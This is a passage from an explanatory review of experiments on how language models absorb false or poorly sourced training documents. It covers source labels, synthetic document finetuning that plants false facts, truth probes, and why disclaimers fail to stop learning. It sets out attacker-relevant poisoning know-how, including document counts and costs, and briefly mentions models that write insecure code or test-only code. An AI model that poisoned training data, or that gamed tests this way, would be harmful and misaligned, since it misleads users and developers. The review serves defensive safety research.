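| Newspaper and novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report and novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper and social media | 60.7% |
| Scientific report and social media | 59.1% |
| Good and poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Newspaper and scientific report | 50.3% |
| Social media and novel | 50.2% |

These are also pairwise comparisons, but each version of a fact was a single answer, and both versions appeared equally often. Neither had the automatic advantage that a correct solution has over one of ten possible errors. The scores still don't show how strong the preference was, because a narrow win counts as much as a wide one. The preference also varied a lot between types of fact, with the newspaper version beating the novel version on 80.1% of birth dates but only 55.0% of employers.

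These results could reflect trust, but formal texts may also present facts in a way that is easier to learn. The model learned faster from newspapers and scientific reports even when there were no conflicting documents. A match in style between the training documents and the test doesn't explain the preference, since the model still favored newspapers over novels in 64.8% of comparisons when the test statements were written in the style of a novel.

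A further experiment gives better evidence that models learn which sources to favour. Li and colleagues began each text with the name of an invented newspaper from one of two groups, A and B. For some of the people described, up to nine neutral texts supported A's version for each one that supported B's. For others, A and B disagreed and there were no neutral texts. The model favoured A's version for these people too, and the preference grew with the imbalance in support. When A and B had equal support, the model had almost no preference.

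The model could learn this preference even when both groups had the same newspaper name and differed only in whether the issue number was above or below 1,000. In the experiment with newspaper names, the preference grew over training and levelled off at about the tenth pass through the data.

The same method changed the model's preference for newspapers over novels. The preference disappeared when equal numbers of texts supported each, and the model favoured the novels when nine in ten texts supported them. Li and colleagues conclude that models learn to favour the features of texts that agree with most of their other training data.

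This would usually favour accurate sources if most documents on a subject are accurate. But an attacker can write several documents that support one another, and can easily imitate a newspaper. The Viking anchor hoax already has the style that Li and colleagues' model favoured. Slocum and colleagues found that making the names and institutions in planted documents more or less credible barely changed how much a model believed the documents, although replacing technical language with everyday language reduced belief somewhat.

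### Telling a model where a document came from

Developers could make sources easier to recognise by putting a label, such as a web address, before each document. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested a simple version of this with invented biographies. One-eighth of the training text was about people who each appeared 100 times. The rest was junk, drawn from biographies of 100 million people, so hardly anyone in it appeared twice.

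Allen-Zhu and Li found that adding junk to the training data reduced how much a model stored from useful biographies by a factor of up to 20. Putting a special token before every useful biography, without telling the model what the token meant, shrank that reduction to a factor of 2. They estimate that models store about 1 bit per parameter when they see each fact 100 times. A model with 100 million parameters would therefore store about 100 million bits without junk, as few as 5 million with junk, and about 50 million with both junk and the token.

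But the junk wasn't false. Learning it didn't help the model predict later text because its facts almost never came up again. When the researchers replaced it with biographies of only 1,000 people, repeated many times, the model stored as much about the useful group as it had without any junk. So the token helped the model identify a source whose facts recur, and a false claim that an attacker repeated in hundreds of documents would recur too.

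In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the web addresses of real documents before their text for the first 90% of pretraining. They left the addresses out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens did as well, on average over ten benchmarks, as one trained normally on 240 billion.

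The model had learned to associate web addresses with different kinds of answer. On a test of common sense, it scored 60.9% when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site, 54.7% with no address and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. This is closer to learned trust than a general gain in efficiency is. But the score measures how the model answers after seeing an address, and a model could give worse answers after 4chan's address even if it had learned just as much from 4chan's posts.

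Replacing every address with a random string during training gave the same average score over the ten benchmarks. The labels seem to help by showing which documents belong together, and the model doesn't need to understand the names. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model might learn to prioritise useful sources, or might just organise what it learns better without judging their quality, but they don't know which.

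Their results on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of popular misconceptions, don't settle the matter either. Adding addresses raised the score from 35.2 to 38.5, but training normally on an extra 80 billion tokens raised it to 37.8. The researchers also trained only one model in each condition.

*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) compared several kinds of label in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Full web addresses sped up training, but scores for educational quality did not, and combining the two removed the benefit of the addresses. The scores may have been a weak guide to which documents deserve more weight, because the training data had already been selected for quality, leaving less for them to distinguish, and because an educational text can still be wrong.

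The benefit of addresses also depended on the test. When each prompt included five worked examples, average accuracy rose from 46.7% with ordinary training to 47.8% with addresses. Without examples, it rose from 46.7% to 46.9%. Fan and colleagues could not reproduce the gain from Gao and colleagues' exact procedure, possibly because their data and evaluation differed.

Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) found that training on labelled text can make a model worse at recognising the source of unlabelled text (*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*). They generated sequences of symbols from artificial grammars. Five choices between two sets of rules determined each grammar, and a label could reveal some or all of those choices. For the models trained with labels, half the training sequences were labelled. The researchers then gave each model the start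 of an unlabelled sequence and checked how often it finished the sequence grammatically.

| Symbols in the prompt | No labels in training | Labels for three choices | Labels for all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81.0% | 7.2% | 0% |
| 10 | 83.4% | 88.4% | 74.0% |
| 25 | 81.6% | 87.8% | 83.0% |
| 50 | 83.4% | 85.6% | 82.4% |

The models trained with detailed labels did very badly on short prompts. Linear probes found that these models' activations contained less information about which grammar had produced the text, which may explain the poor results. Perhaps the models had relied on the labels and learned less about identifying a grammar from a few symbols. If real models behave the same way, training with source labels could make them worse at recognising a short, unlabelled text as unreliable.

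All four papers measured how efficiently models learned or how well they performed. Testing whether labels protect against poisoning would require planting the same false claim under a reputable address and a disreputable one, then comparing how much the model internalised it in each case.

### Would large models do the same?

These experiments show that ordinary training can make a model favour some text over other text. They are weaker evidence about how much current chatbots do so, and extrapolating from model size would be risky. Krasheninnikov and colleagues and Li and colleagues both found larger effects in larger models, but in Krestnikov's experiments the preference for correct answers over random errors stayed between 54.5% and 56.8% in models from 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. Architecture may also matter, since an older design almost the same size as the smallest of these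 models scored only 51.2%.

The artificial datasets also contain far more disagreement than ordinary text. Most statements on the web aren't paired with a conflicting one, but in Krestnikov's main experiment every correct solution was paired with a wrong one, and Li and colleagues gave every invented person two conflicting biographies.

Real sources are also less clear-cut than the artificial ones. A newspaper can be accurate about elections and careless about medicine, and the same false story may appear on reliable and unreliable sites. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' main experiment used tags that were always right or always wrong, and the model trained on the first set of data 20 times. Both choices could make the effect larger than anything in pretraining, where a model may see a document only once. But their model had only about 1,000 definitions from each source, while a large website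 can contribute millions of pages, so a real model could have much more evidence about how reliable a source is.

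## Planted false facts: how far implausibility protects a model

In most of the experiments so far, the training documents described invented people or events, so they contradicted little that the model had already learned. A claim that conflicts with what the model has learned should be harder to plant, and an absurd claim should be harder to plant than a plausible one. Researchers have tested this with false facts ranging from believable news to a different law of gravity. This is the most direct test of whether a model learns less from implausible documents.

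### How researchers plant a false fact

The usual way to plant a false fact is synthetic document finetuning, which is further training on many machine-written documents that all assume a chosen claim is true. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) reported in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* that it could insert all but the most implausible beliefs. They intended it for safety research, for instance to overwrite a model's knowledge of dangerous topics with falsehoods, but an attacker could use it too.

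Slocum and colleagues extended this work with 24 false facts in four classes. The classes depend partly on a model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends.

| Class | Facts | Example | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance, not the square | Basic science or history |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
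| Before the cutoff | 5 | In August 2022, Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution | Reports of a real event |
| After the cutoff | 5 | An uprising against Syria's President Assad failed in December 2024 | Nothing in the training data |

For each fact, the procedure was as follows:

1. They wrote a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the fact is true. The one for a claim about stock traders and the Fibonacci sequence names a discoverer, cites an analysis of 14 million trades and explains what happens in traders' brains.
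2. A language model used the description to plan and write 40,000 varied documents, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, and then revised them. They averaged about 500 tokens each.
3. The researchers added 40,000 ordinary web pages, so that the finetuned model would be less likely to bring up the fact when discussing other subjects.
4. They finetuned Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight chat model, to predict the text of all these documents, as in pretraining.

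Writing the documents for one fact cost about $80, which most attackers could afford. Making them half of a model's training data would be much harder. In a pretraining set of 15 trillion tokens, the 20 million tokens about one fact would be one token in 750,000. The experiments therefore show how the effect of poisoned documents depends on plausibility, but not how many web pages an attacker would need.

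### Which facts the models came to believe

Slocum and colleagues tested whether each planted fact affected the model's answers on related subjects. One of the egregious falsehoods was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They asked the finetuned model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for bakery kitchens and estimate what bakeries spend on equipment maintenance. Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, classified each answer as consistent with the false fact or the true one. The results leave out answers it classed as ambiguous, so they may overstate how often the models' answers reflected the false fact.

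The finetuned models usually acted on the planted facts in practical tasks, except for the egregious ones. But even an egregious fact could affect answers on distantly related topics. The model trained on the false law of gravity changed its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

Most of the beliefs also survived a challenge. In one test, belief fell only slightly when the researchers told the model that somebody had just finetuned it on something false and asked it to answer from common sense and first principles. The model trained on the Kansas story still answered that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, although 59% of voters had rejected it. A model that had only been given the false story in its prompt gave the correct result under the same instruction. Unlike finetuning, a prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so a challenge can bring out what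 the model knew before.

The egregious facts were more fragile. Models often abandoned them when asked to find the errors in a text, or when shown full descriptions of the true and false versions and asked which was more likely. But the model trained on the false law of gravity, which could detect the falsehood when asked to criticise it, still used that law to solve physics problems when it wasn't asked for criticism.

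Bertolazzi and colleagues had found that written reasoning made models better at separating validity from truth. Slocum and colleagues planted six false facts in Qwen3-32B, which is trained to reason in writing, and varied how long it reasoned, up to about 1,200 tokens. The amount of reasoning had almost no effect on whether the model believed the facts, even though the instructions told it to look for contradictions. In one response, the model recalled that 350°F is common advice for cakes but still settled on 450°F. It switched between the true and false answers during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. When it did, it usually moved towards the truth on egregious facts but towards the falsehood on more plausible ones.

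The facts dated after the cutoff are weaker evidence of what training can do, because the original model already favoured many of the false versions. The researchers had picked surprising real events, such as the fall of Assad's government, so the false versions, in which nothing so dramatic happened, looked more likely.

### How many documents a false fact needs

Slocum and colleagues repeated the training with 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents per fact. Belief typically appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 million to 5 million tokens. At 10,000 documents, models gave the false answer to most direct questions about the subtle facts and the ones dated before the cutoff. Belief in the egregious facts was still rising between 10,000 and 40,000 documents.

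Egregious facts also required more varied documents. In another experiment, the researchers kept the amount of training the same but used fewer documents, each repeated more often. This made little difference for the more plausible facts, but it reduced belief in the egregious claim that programmers widely use a comment saying "ignore below" and that most code reviewers skip whatever follows it. On open-ended questions, belief in this claim fell from 80% with 40,000 different documents to 50% with 2,000 repeated ones.

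Implausible facts therefore take more documents to plant, but perhaps only a few times as many. Needing four times as many would matter to someone editing web pages by hand, but not much to someone who can generate 40,000 documents for $80.

### Documents that disagree with one another

The documents also had to agree with one another. Slocum and colleagues started with a poor set that contained vague statements, leftover placeholders and details that conflicted with the description of the false world, then had a model revise it in different ways. Belief rose substantially when the revisions made the documents consistent with the description or made them support the claim more directly. Making the documents look more realistic mattered much less.

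This is some of the clearest evidence that incoherence limits what a model learns, although the incoherence is partly between documents. The effect doesn't require the model to detect anything. If bakers use 450°F in one document and 400°F in another, training on the second partly undoes the effect of the first. Similarly, in Krestnikov's experiments with mathematics, random errors had less influence than a systematic false rule.

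A lack of consistency may also explain why one attempt to plant falsehoods failed. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models meant to know little about biology that could help someone make a weapon. They did this mainly by removing documents on the subject from the training data. One version of the filter lowered the score on a four-option test from 43.6% to 33.9%, where guessing would give 25%.

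They then tested whether adding false documents would lower scores further. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrote a collection of biology papers in two ways. The subtle version contained errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice, and the radical version changed so much that it was partly nonsense. The researchers mixed these documents into the last stage of training.

Neither version clearly improved on filtering alone. The false documents seemed to slow down relearning slightly when the researchers later finetuned the models on accurate papers, but they often raised test scores instead of lowering them. O'Brien and colleagues suggest two reasons:

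- The documents may have made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess answers from superficial clues.
- Claude had rewritten each document separately, so the collection didn't tell one consistent false story.

The second reason fits Slocum and colleagues' result, since their documents all came from a shared description. But comparing subtle and radical corruption can't show which kind a model believes more readily, because the test measured whether models could pick the right answers and didn't check whether they had adopted any of the false ones.

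### What predicts whether a planted fact succeeds

The four classes are only a rough guide to plausibility, so Slocum and colleagues also measured how plausible the original model found each of the 24 facts. They did this in two ways:

- They asked the model to rate the fact from 1 (impossible) to 10 (true), with 5 for claims that are false but conceivable.
- They gave the model questions with two possible answers, one matching the false fact and one matching the truth, and recorded the log-probability of the false answer.

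They then used each measure to predict how strongly the model would believe the fact after training. The rating was a relatively weak predictor. The log-probability did much better, accounting for about 60% of the variation between facts on most tests of belief (*r*² near 0.6).

The two measures can differ because a rating is much coarser than a probability. Suppose a model rates two claims as equally implausible, at 2 out of 10, but gives the false answer a probability of 0.001 for one and 0.2 for the other. The second claim is probably much easier to plant.

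When a user asks a model whether an article is believable, the reply resembles the rating, which is a poor guide to how much the model would learn from the article. A developer trying to find the false documents most likely to change a model would do better to test how the model answers questions about the documents' claims. The log-probability in this experiment also differs from the loss on the documents, which can be ordinary even when their central claim is very surprising.

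The log-probability measure may be a weaker predictor than it appears. It has an advantage on one of the tests of belief, which uses the same two-answer questions, and the sample was only 24 facts. The result also doesn't show that the model's assessment of a claim protects the model. The law of gravity appears in thousands of textbooks, while far fewer documents describe what Roman concrete absorbs. An egregious claim may be hard to plant because it contradicts so much of the training data, whether or not the model represents it as absurd.

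### Ending lower is different from changing less

A model resists a false claim when training changes its belief in that claim little, but most of these results describe how strong the belief was after training. In a hypothetical example, training raises the probability a model gives to an absurd claim from 0.02 to 0.70, and to a plausible one from 0.40 to 0.95. The absurd claim ends with a lower probability even though training raised it more, by 0.68 compared with 0.55.

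*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a post about experiments with two small Llama models, looked at the change directly. It used three facts that earlier work had classed as egregious, and measured belief with a truth probe whose output is a probability. These are the results for the model with 8 billion parameters:

| Planted fact | Documents | Before training | After training |
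|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong instructions for baking cakes | 40,000 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Astronomers found a new dwarf planet in 2024 | 60,000 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| The results of calculations depend on location | 80,000 | 0.40 | 0.94 |

The cake claim started and ended with the lowest score, but its score rose four times as much as the planet claim's. It also had the fewest documents, so we can't tell from the table how much of its lower final score is due to implausibility. The planet claim already scored as likely on the probe, so it was hardly egregious by that measure and its score had little room to rise.

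The post also examined statements that each planted fact makes more likely, such as one about schools updating their science curricula after the discovery of a planet, and the negations of those statements. The statements with the lowest starting probabilities rose most, and the negations with the highest starting probabilities fell most. The post concludes that extreme beliefs shift more than moderate ones.

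The data don't fully support that conclusion. A probability near zero has more room to rise than to fall, and the opposite holds near one. In the larger model, the statements that should have become more likely hardly changed on average for two of the three facts. Training may have pushed many of the probe's scores towards the middle. Unrelated control statements showed no such trend, which suggests that noise in the probe isn't the whole explanation. Still, the results don't support the idea that a model's most confident beliefs are the hardest to change.

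Training on false facts also weakened the separation between ordinary truths and falsehoods. The post tested this with 40 simple statements, such as "The Great Wall of China is in China" and "Shakespeare wrote The Hunger Games." For the larger model, the average probabilities were:

| Finetuning data | True statements | False statements |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| False: cakes | 0.83 | 0.04 |
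| False: dwarf planet | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| False: calculations | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| Conversations about booking trips | 0.91 | 0.04 |
| Conversations with a helpful assistant | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Correct mathematics problems | 0.80 | 0.05 |

Most of the change came from lower scores for true statements, not higher scores for false ones. It persisted with a new probe fitted after training, so a mismatch between the old probe and the trained model doesn't fully explain it. But accurate mathematics problems reduced the separation almost as much as the false facts did on average, so some of the effect may come from training on an unusual kind of text, whether true or false.

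### Do planted facts look true in the activations?

Slocum and colleagues used two kinds of probe to compare planted facts with genuine knowledge. They trained the standard probe on 200 true and false statements about unrelated subjects, such as whether a named airline is a company or a plant, then applied it to the finetuned 70-billion-parameter model. They counted a success for the planted fact only if the probe classified the false answer to a question as true and the correct answer as false.

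The probe classified most planted facts as true, except the most egregious ones. It gave a similar result when the false fact was only in the prompt, even though models often abandoned such facts when challenged. Passing a truth probe is therefore weak evidence of a lasting belief. The probe's result also depended on format. When the researchers tested it on short conversations instead of multiple-choice questions, it often rated the false version as more likely to be true, even in the original model, which had never been trained on the false facts.

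The second test asks whether any direction in the activations can separate planted falsehoods from true statements. To find out, the researchers:

1. planted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B, using the same kind of synthetic documents for both;
2. added 20 facts that they had not planted;
3. trained a linear probe to separate true from false statements about 59 of the 60 facts;
4. tested the probe on the remaining fact, and repeated this for each fact in turn.

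Slocum and colleagues call this an adversarial probe, because its training includes examples of planted falsehoods. It detected most of them, but no direction found this way could distinguish all five facts dated after the cutoff, and three of the five dated before it, from genuine knowledge. So the false facts that are easiest to plant are also the hardest to detect afterwards. A developer would also have trouble using such a probe against a real attack, because training it requires known examples of planted falsehoods.

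The probe might catch a fact because the way the model learned it changed the activations, not because the model disbelieves it. The researchers also planted true facts to control for this, since a probe that only detected synthetic documents would have flagged those too. When they left the planted true facts out, the probe caught more of the plausible falsehoods, which suggests that synthetic documents themselves leave a detectable trace.

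To see what the adversarial probe was responding to, the researchers also broke its direction down into features that a separate tool had learned to recognise in the activations. Some features concerned false statements and conspiracy theories. Others responded to hypothetical scenarios, or to whether something is normal or conventional. The synthetic documents used words for surprise much more often than ordinary web text did, so the probe may partly have learned which facts came with such words. This also gave the researchers a way to find planted facts without a probe. They asked finetuned models whether they had any surprising beliefs, and the answers often included the planted facts.

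The models' behaviour also shows that the probe's result can differ from what the model believes. The adversarial probe detected the subtle false facts in the smaller model, but the larger model usually defended facts of this kind in a debate.

### A signal of falsity that training removes

A probe requires labelled examples, and it may find a difference that has nothing to do with truth. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) used another method, the Jacobian lens, to check whether a model's activations favour words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken". At a middle layer *l*, the lens multiplies the activations *h*ₗ by a fitted matrix *J*ₗ, which approximates the activations' effect on the final layer. The model's usual final step then converts the result into a score for every token. These scores rank the words that the activations favour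 at that point, even if the model never writes them.

The researchers finetuned 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, each on 10,000 documents about a different false fact. They then put facts in the prompt without asking whether they were true. Just after each fact, they counted how many of the ten highest-ranked tokens at each of several layers were on a list of English and Chinese words for falsity, and averaged the count over those layers.

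| Model | Fact in the prompt | Falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Finetuned on one false fact | The false fact it was trained on | 0.006 |
| Finetuned on one false fact | False facts from the other copies' training | 0.324 |

The original model's activations distinguished false facts from true ones even though nobody had asked it to judge them. This supports the second step of the argument from detection to resistance, that the signal is present while a model processes the text. But the results count against the third step, that the signal reduces how much the model learns in training. Finetuning still planted the facts despite a strong average signal at the start, and by the end the signal had disappeared for the planted fact but remained for others.

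This comparison is limited because the lens was applied to a short statement in a chat prompt, not to a long article during training, when the signal may have been weaker. The method can also miss doubts that aren't encoded as words on the list. That may be why the adversarial probe could still separate many planted facts from genuine knowledge, although the two teams used different models and documents. Finetuning may also have changed how the models encode information, but this is a less likely explanation for the missing signal because fitting a new lens to each finetuned model gave similar results.

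The signal for other false facts also fell, from 0.534 to 0.324. A second test suggests that training on one false fact can make a model more likely to accept other invented things. Sutradhar and Roger took 24 invented names, such as a mineral called orrenite, and paired each with a real thing of the same kind, in this case olivine. They asked models whether each was real or fictional and recorded the probability of "real" as the next word.

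| Model | "Real" for real things | "Real" for invented things | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| Finetuned on one false fact (average of 25) | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
| Finetuned on many false facts, each stated in the prompt | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |

The models became more likely to call invented things real, perhaps because the training documents confidently discuss things that don't exist. The models did not begin to doubt real things. Famous fiction was less affected, and for names such as Hogwarts the difference fell only from 0.992 to 0.925, presumably because the models had read many texts that treat Hogwarts as fictional.

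The last row comes from Sutradhar and Roger's main project, which was to train a single model to believe whatever fact appears in a marked part of its prompt. Each training document came after a statement of its false fact, so the model could learn to accept the fact only when the prompt contained it. That may be why this model kept more of its ability to recognise invented names, even though it trained on far more falsehoods.

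This loss of ability gives defenders a reason to screen documents with a copy of the model that has not trained on them. A poisoned model may have become worse at recognising both the false fact it learned and other invented facts. These tests don't address whether it would also need fewer documents to learn a second false fact.

### Larger models believed planted facts at least as much

The results so far compare documents or facts within one model. To compare models of different sizes, Slocum and colleagues planted six of their facts in models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 families, with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. Two of the facts were egregious, two were subtle and two were dated before the cutoff.

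Larger models believed the planted facts at least as strongly as smaller ones. Size made little difference on open-ended questions, because even the small models usually gave the false answer. The trend towards stronger belief in larger models was clearer on questions with two possible answers and when models compared full descriptions of the true and false worlds, even though that comparison gives a model its best opportunity to detect the falsehood. Slocum and colleagues suggest that larger models generalise better from small amounts of finetuning data. If so, this may outweigh any advantage they have in recognising errors.

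They saw the same pattern in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, the most capable they tested. OpenAI didn't offer finetuning on plain documents, so the researchers finetuned the models on invented conversations in which the assistant states the false fact. The training implanted the false facts most strongly in the largest GPT-4.1 model.

This is indirect evidence against the idea that better detection makes a model harder to poison, because the researchers compared models by size and general capability and did not measure how well each one recognised the six facts as false before training. They had also developed their method on Llama 3 70B, which showed the strongest belief of the open models, so large Llama models may have believed the facts more partly because the documents happened to suit them. Training on 40,000 documents may also be enough to overwhelm any resistance. Differences between models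 might be easier to see with 1,000 or 2,000 documents, when belief is only beginning to form.

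## Warnings and source cues: recognising a false document and learning it anyway

A more direct test than comparing models of different sizes keeps the model and the false claim the same but makes the documents easier to recognise as false. If recognition protects the model, the model should learn the claim less well from these documents.

### Documents that begin with a warning

Slocum and colleagues tried this by putting a disclaimer at the top of every planted document. One version said the document had been "inserted into LLM training data to make them believe something false". Another called it a fake document from "Makebelievistan". The longest also summarised the false story and identified the untrue parts.

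When the researchers asked models whether these documents were trustworthy, the models easily found the disclaimer and recognised that the documents were false. Models trained on the documents still learned the false facts. The disclaimers weakened belief in the egregious facts but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones.

For plausible claims, this is strong evidence that being able to detect a false document doesn't stop a model from learning it. A disclaimer makes detection about as easy as it could be, and a real attacker won't supply one. The experiment doesn't show whether the model never assessed the documents during training, or registered that they were false and learned from them anyway. Sutradhar and Roger found words for falsity in a model's activations when nobody had asked it for a judgement, which makes the second possibility more likely. But they used a different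 model, and short statements rather than long documents.

The original model could often detect that the documents were machine-written even when they carried no warning. When Slocum and colleagues asked it to rate how synthetic they looked, it rated the documents for many of the facts almost as synthetic as those with a warning. Each finetuned model rated the documents about its own false fact as more realistic than the original model did, and for some plausible facts it rated them as more realistic than ordinary web pages.

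The researchers then tried invented conversations instead of documents, in case chat models read conversations more critically. They put the warning at the start of either the user's question or the assistant's reply, and trained on both sides of the conversation. The warning worked slightly better in the question, but in either position it reduced belief only in the egregious facts.

### Telling a model to pretend

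The researchers did prevent the false beliefs when they began each training conversation with a system prompt (the instructions a developer places before a chat) that described the false world, labelled it as false, and told the model to pretend it was true. When they removed the prompt after training and asked their usual questions, the model did not believe the false facts, whether egregious or plausible. A similar instruction at the top of plain documents prevented belief only in the egregious facts, although it also made models much less likely to choose the false world when they compared full descriptions of the true and false worlds.

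Slocum and colleagues suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. But the instruction to pretend may not be the only cause. The model could predict the replies from the false description already in the prompt, which left less for the weights to learn. This is probably not the whole explanation, because the longest disclaimer also summarised the false story and had little effect.

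Sutradhar and Roger's training method shows that a prompt can limit learning even if it states the false fact without a warning. In a short trial at a low learning rate, which keeps each change to the weights small, the model came to treat the fact as true only when the prompt contained it. At two higher rates, the model also came to treat the fact as true when the prompt did not contain it.

Some developers may want to use this effect deliberately. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes adding a request for an unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, such as a request for code that works only on the given test, in the hope that the model learns to behave that way only on request. A separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that the behaviour is still easy to bring out. Models finetuned on insecure code with a system prompt that called the assistant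 malicious and evil behaved well with an ordinary prompt, but misbehaved when told "You are evil", and sometimes when told "You write secure code".

The meaning of the prompt may matter less than it seems. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), Riché and Warncke attribute part of the effect to the presence of any fixed prompt during training. All of this work concerns behaviour, but a false claim a model learned while pretending might return in the same way. Slocum and colleagues tested without a system prompt, so they couldn't have detected that.

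### More and less credible documents

Models believed Slocum and colleagues' documents about equally whether they named famous people and institutions, believable invented ones or none at all. Replacing technical language with everyday language reduced belief only on some tests. The largest drop came when models compared descriptions of the true and false worlds. Those descriptions are full of technical language, so a mismatch in style may explain part of the drop. The rewriting also made many documents more generic.

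Differences in experimental design may explain why these results seem to conflict with the experiments in which models learned to trust particular tags, newspapers and styles. Li and colleagues measured which of two competing versions a model preferred, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues first gave their model evidence about which tag was reliable. Slocum and colleagues' documents all supported the same claim, and nothing in the finetuning data showed that famous institutions were right more often than obscure ones. A credible source might affect which of two rival claims a model prefers but make little difference to whether it learns a claim with no rival.

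### Using sources in a prompt

Training isn't the only setting in which models recognise a bad source and use it anyway. In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman gave models documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters, each with a web address and written in the style of that site. They told the models to ignore untrustworthy sources, then set three tasks:

- Answer a question when the only relevant document is unreliable. The right response is to decline.
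- Answer a question when a reliable and an unreliable document disagree.
- Summarise a subject from a reliable and an unreliable document, leaving out anything found only in the unreliable one.

These are the failure rates when the unreliable document was a post from 4chan and the reliable one, where there was one, came from Encyclopaedia Britannica:

| Model | Unreliable source only | Sources disagree | Summary |
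|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.5% | 18.3% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 10.3% | 19.7% |
| o4-mini | 95.8% | 1.3% | 23.7% |
| o3 | 99.2% | 1.3% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.3% | 2.7% | 6.7% |

All the models could identify the better sources when asked. The middle column shows that they could also favour a better source when one was available. When none was, most of them repeated the 4chan post's claim. A model that trains on the Viking anchor hoax and has no other account of the pond is in a similar position.

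Writing out their reasoning didn't always help the models. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning identified a document as fan fiction to be used with caution, but its summary still included the story's invented grant programme. The models in the table date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Within the Llama and Gemma families, though, larger models were generally no better than smaller ones.

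Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, removed differences in style by presenting conflicting facts about invented people, places and products as plain tables. They had 13 open-weight models choose between two answers, first without sources and then with them, and measured how far the probabilities moved. If a model assigns 50% to each of two birth dates without sources, then 65% to the one from a government agency when the sources are shown, its preference for that source is 15 percentage points.

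The models generally trusted governments most, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. But repetition could reverse this order. When Schuster and colleagues showed a social media user's table twice and the government's once, every model favoured the social media user, and preferences shifted by 30 points on average. The shift was 34 points when the two copies were attributed to different users, but only 6 when both users were named above a single copy. The models therefore responded mainly to repeated text rather than to the number of people who agreed. Telling them that repetition should not influence their choice helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order.

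Models' statements about credibility were also an imperfect guide to their choices. Schuster and colleagues compared the two in 195 combinations of model and source pair. The model's stated preference had the same direction as its choices but was stronger in 139 combinations, and had the opposite direction in 38.

A third experiment measured how much weight models give to a source's stated reliability. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) added hints such as "My dog thinks the answer is (B)" to four-option questions and had small reasoning models answer hundreds of times. They measured how much the hints changed the log-odds of the suggested answer, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the fraction of answers in which the model chose it.

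For a source of known accuracy, we can calculate what the change should be. Suppose the source is right with probability *r* and otherwise picks evenly among the three wrong options. It suggests B with probability *r* if B is correct and (1 − *r*)/3 if B is wrong. The log-odds of B should therefore change by

ln(3*r* / (1 − *r*))

This is zero at an accuracy of 25%, which is no better than guessing, and negative below that. Raising the accuracy from 5% to 95% should increase it by 5.89, but it rose by 1.46 for Qwen 3.5 2B and 0.40 for Gemma 4 E2B. Both models moved towards the suggested answer even when told in the prompt that the source was never right.

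They also moved towards suggestions from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you", by about 0.44 in log-odds on average, which would raise a 25% chance of choosing an answer to 34%. The dog's suggestions had a much larger effect, at least 2, which would raise 25% to at least 71%. So the warning reduced the hint's influence but didn't eliminate it. By contrast, when a professor said that the answer was *not* B, the log-odds of B fell by 3.1 for Qwen and 1.5 for Gemma. These models could use a direct denial, but they gave too little weight to a source's unreliability. Both are very small, and larger models may respond more sensibly.

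### Why warnings might fail in training

The training objective can't fully explain why a model learns a false claim from a document that warns against it. The loss doesn't depend on truth, so the model still has to predict 450°F in a baking article that begins with a warning. But, as with the Monday satire, it could learn to do so only in such articles and keep 350°F everywhere else. The random web pages mixed into the training data probably contained little about oven temperatures, so they did little to favour this narrower change. The training conversations about pretending also rewarded the model for predicting false statements, yet the model didn't adopt the false belief from them.

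Another possibility is that the model learns the warning and the claim separately. It might learn that certain documents open with a warning and that bakers use 450°F, but not connect the two when asked about cakes. A prompt keeps the claim and its source together. When Sutradhar and Roger's original model went along with a false fact in its prompt, it almost always named the prompt as the source, whereas a model finetuned on documents usually presents the fact as its own knowledge.

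Slocum and colleagues' standard method offers some support for this explanation. They put the same meaningless marker before every planted document and didn't train the model to predict the marker. This made models less likely to bring up the false fact in unrelated conversations, but hardly affected whether they believed it. But separate learning doesn't easily explain why warnings weakened belief in the egregious facts. Perhaps the model's existing knowledge made it easier to confine those claims to documents with a warning. A direct test would be to ask a model trained on such documents whether it remembers any warnings about the claim.

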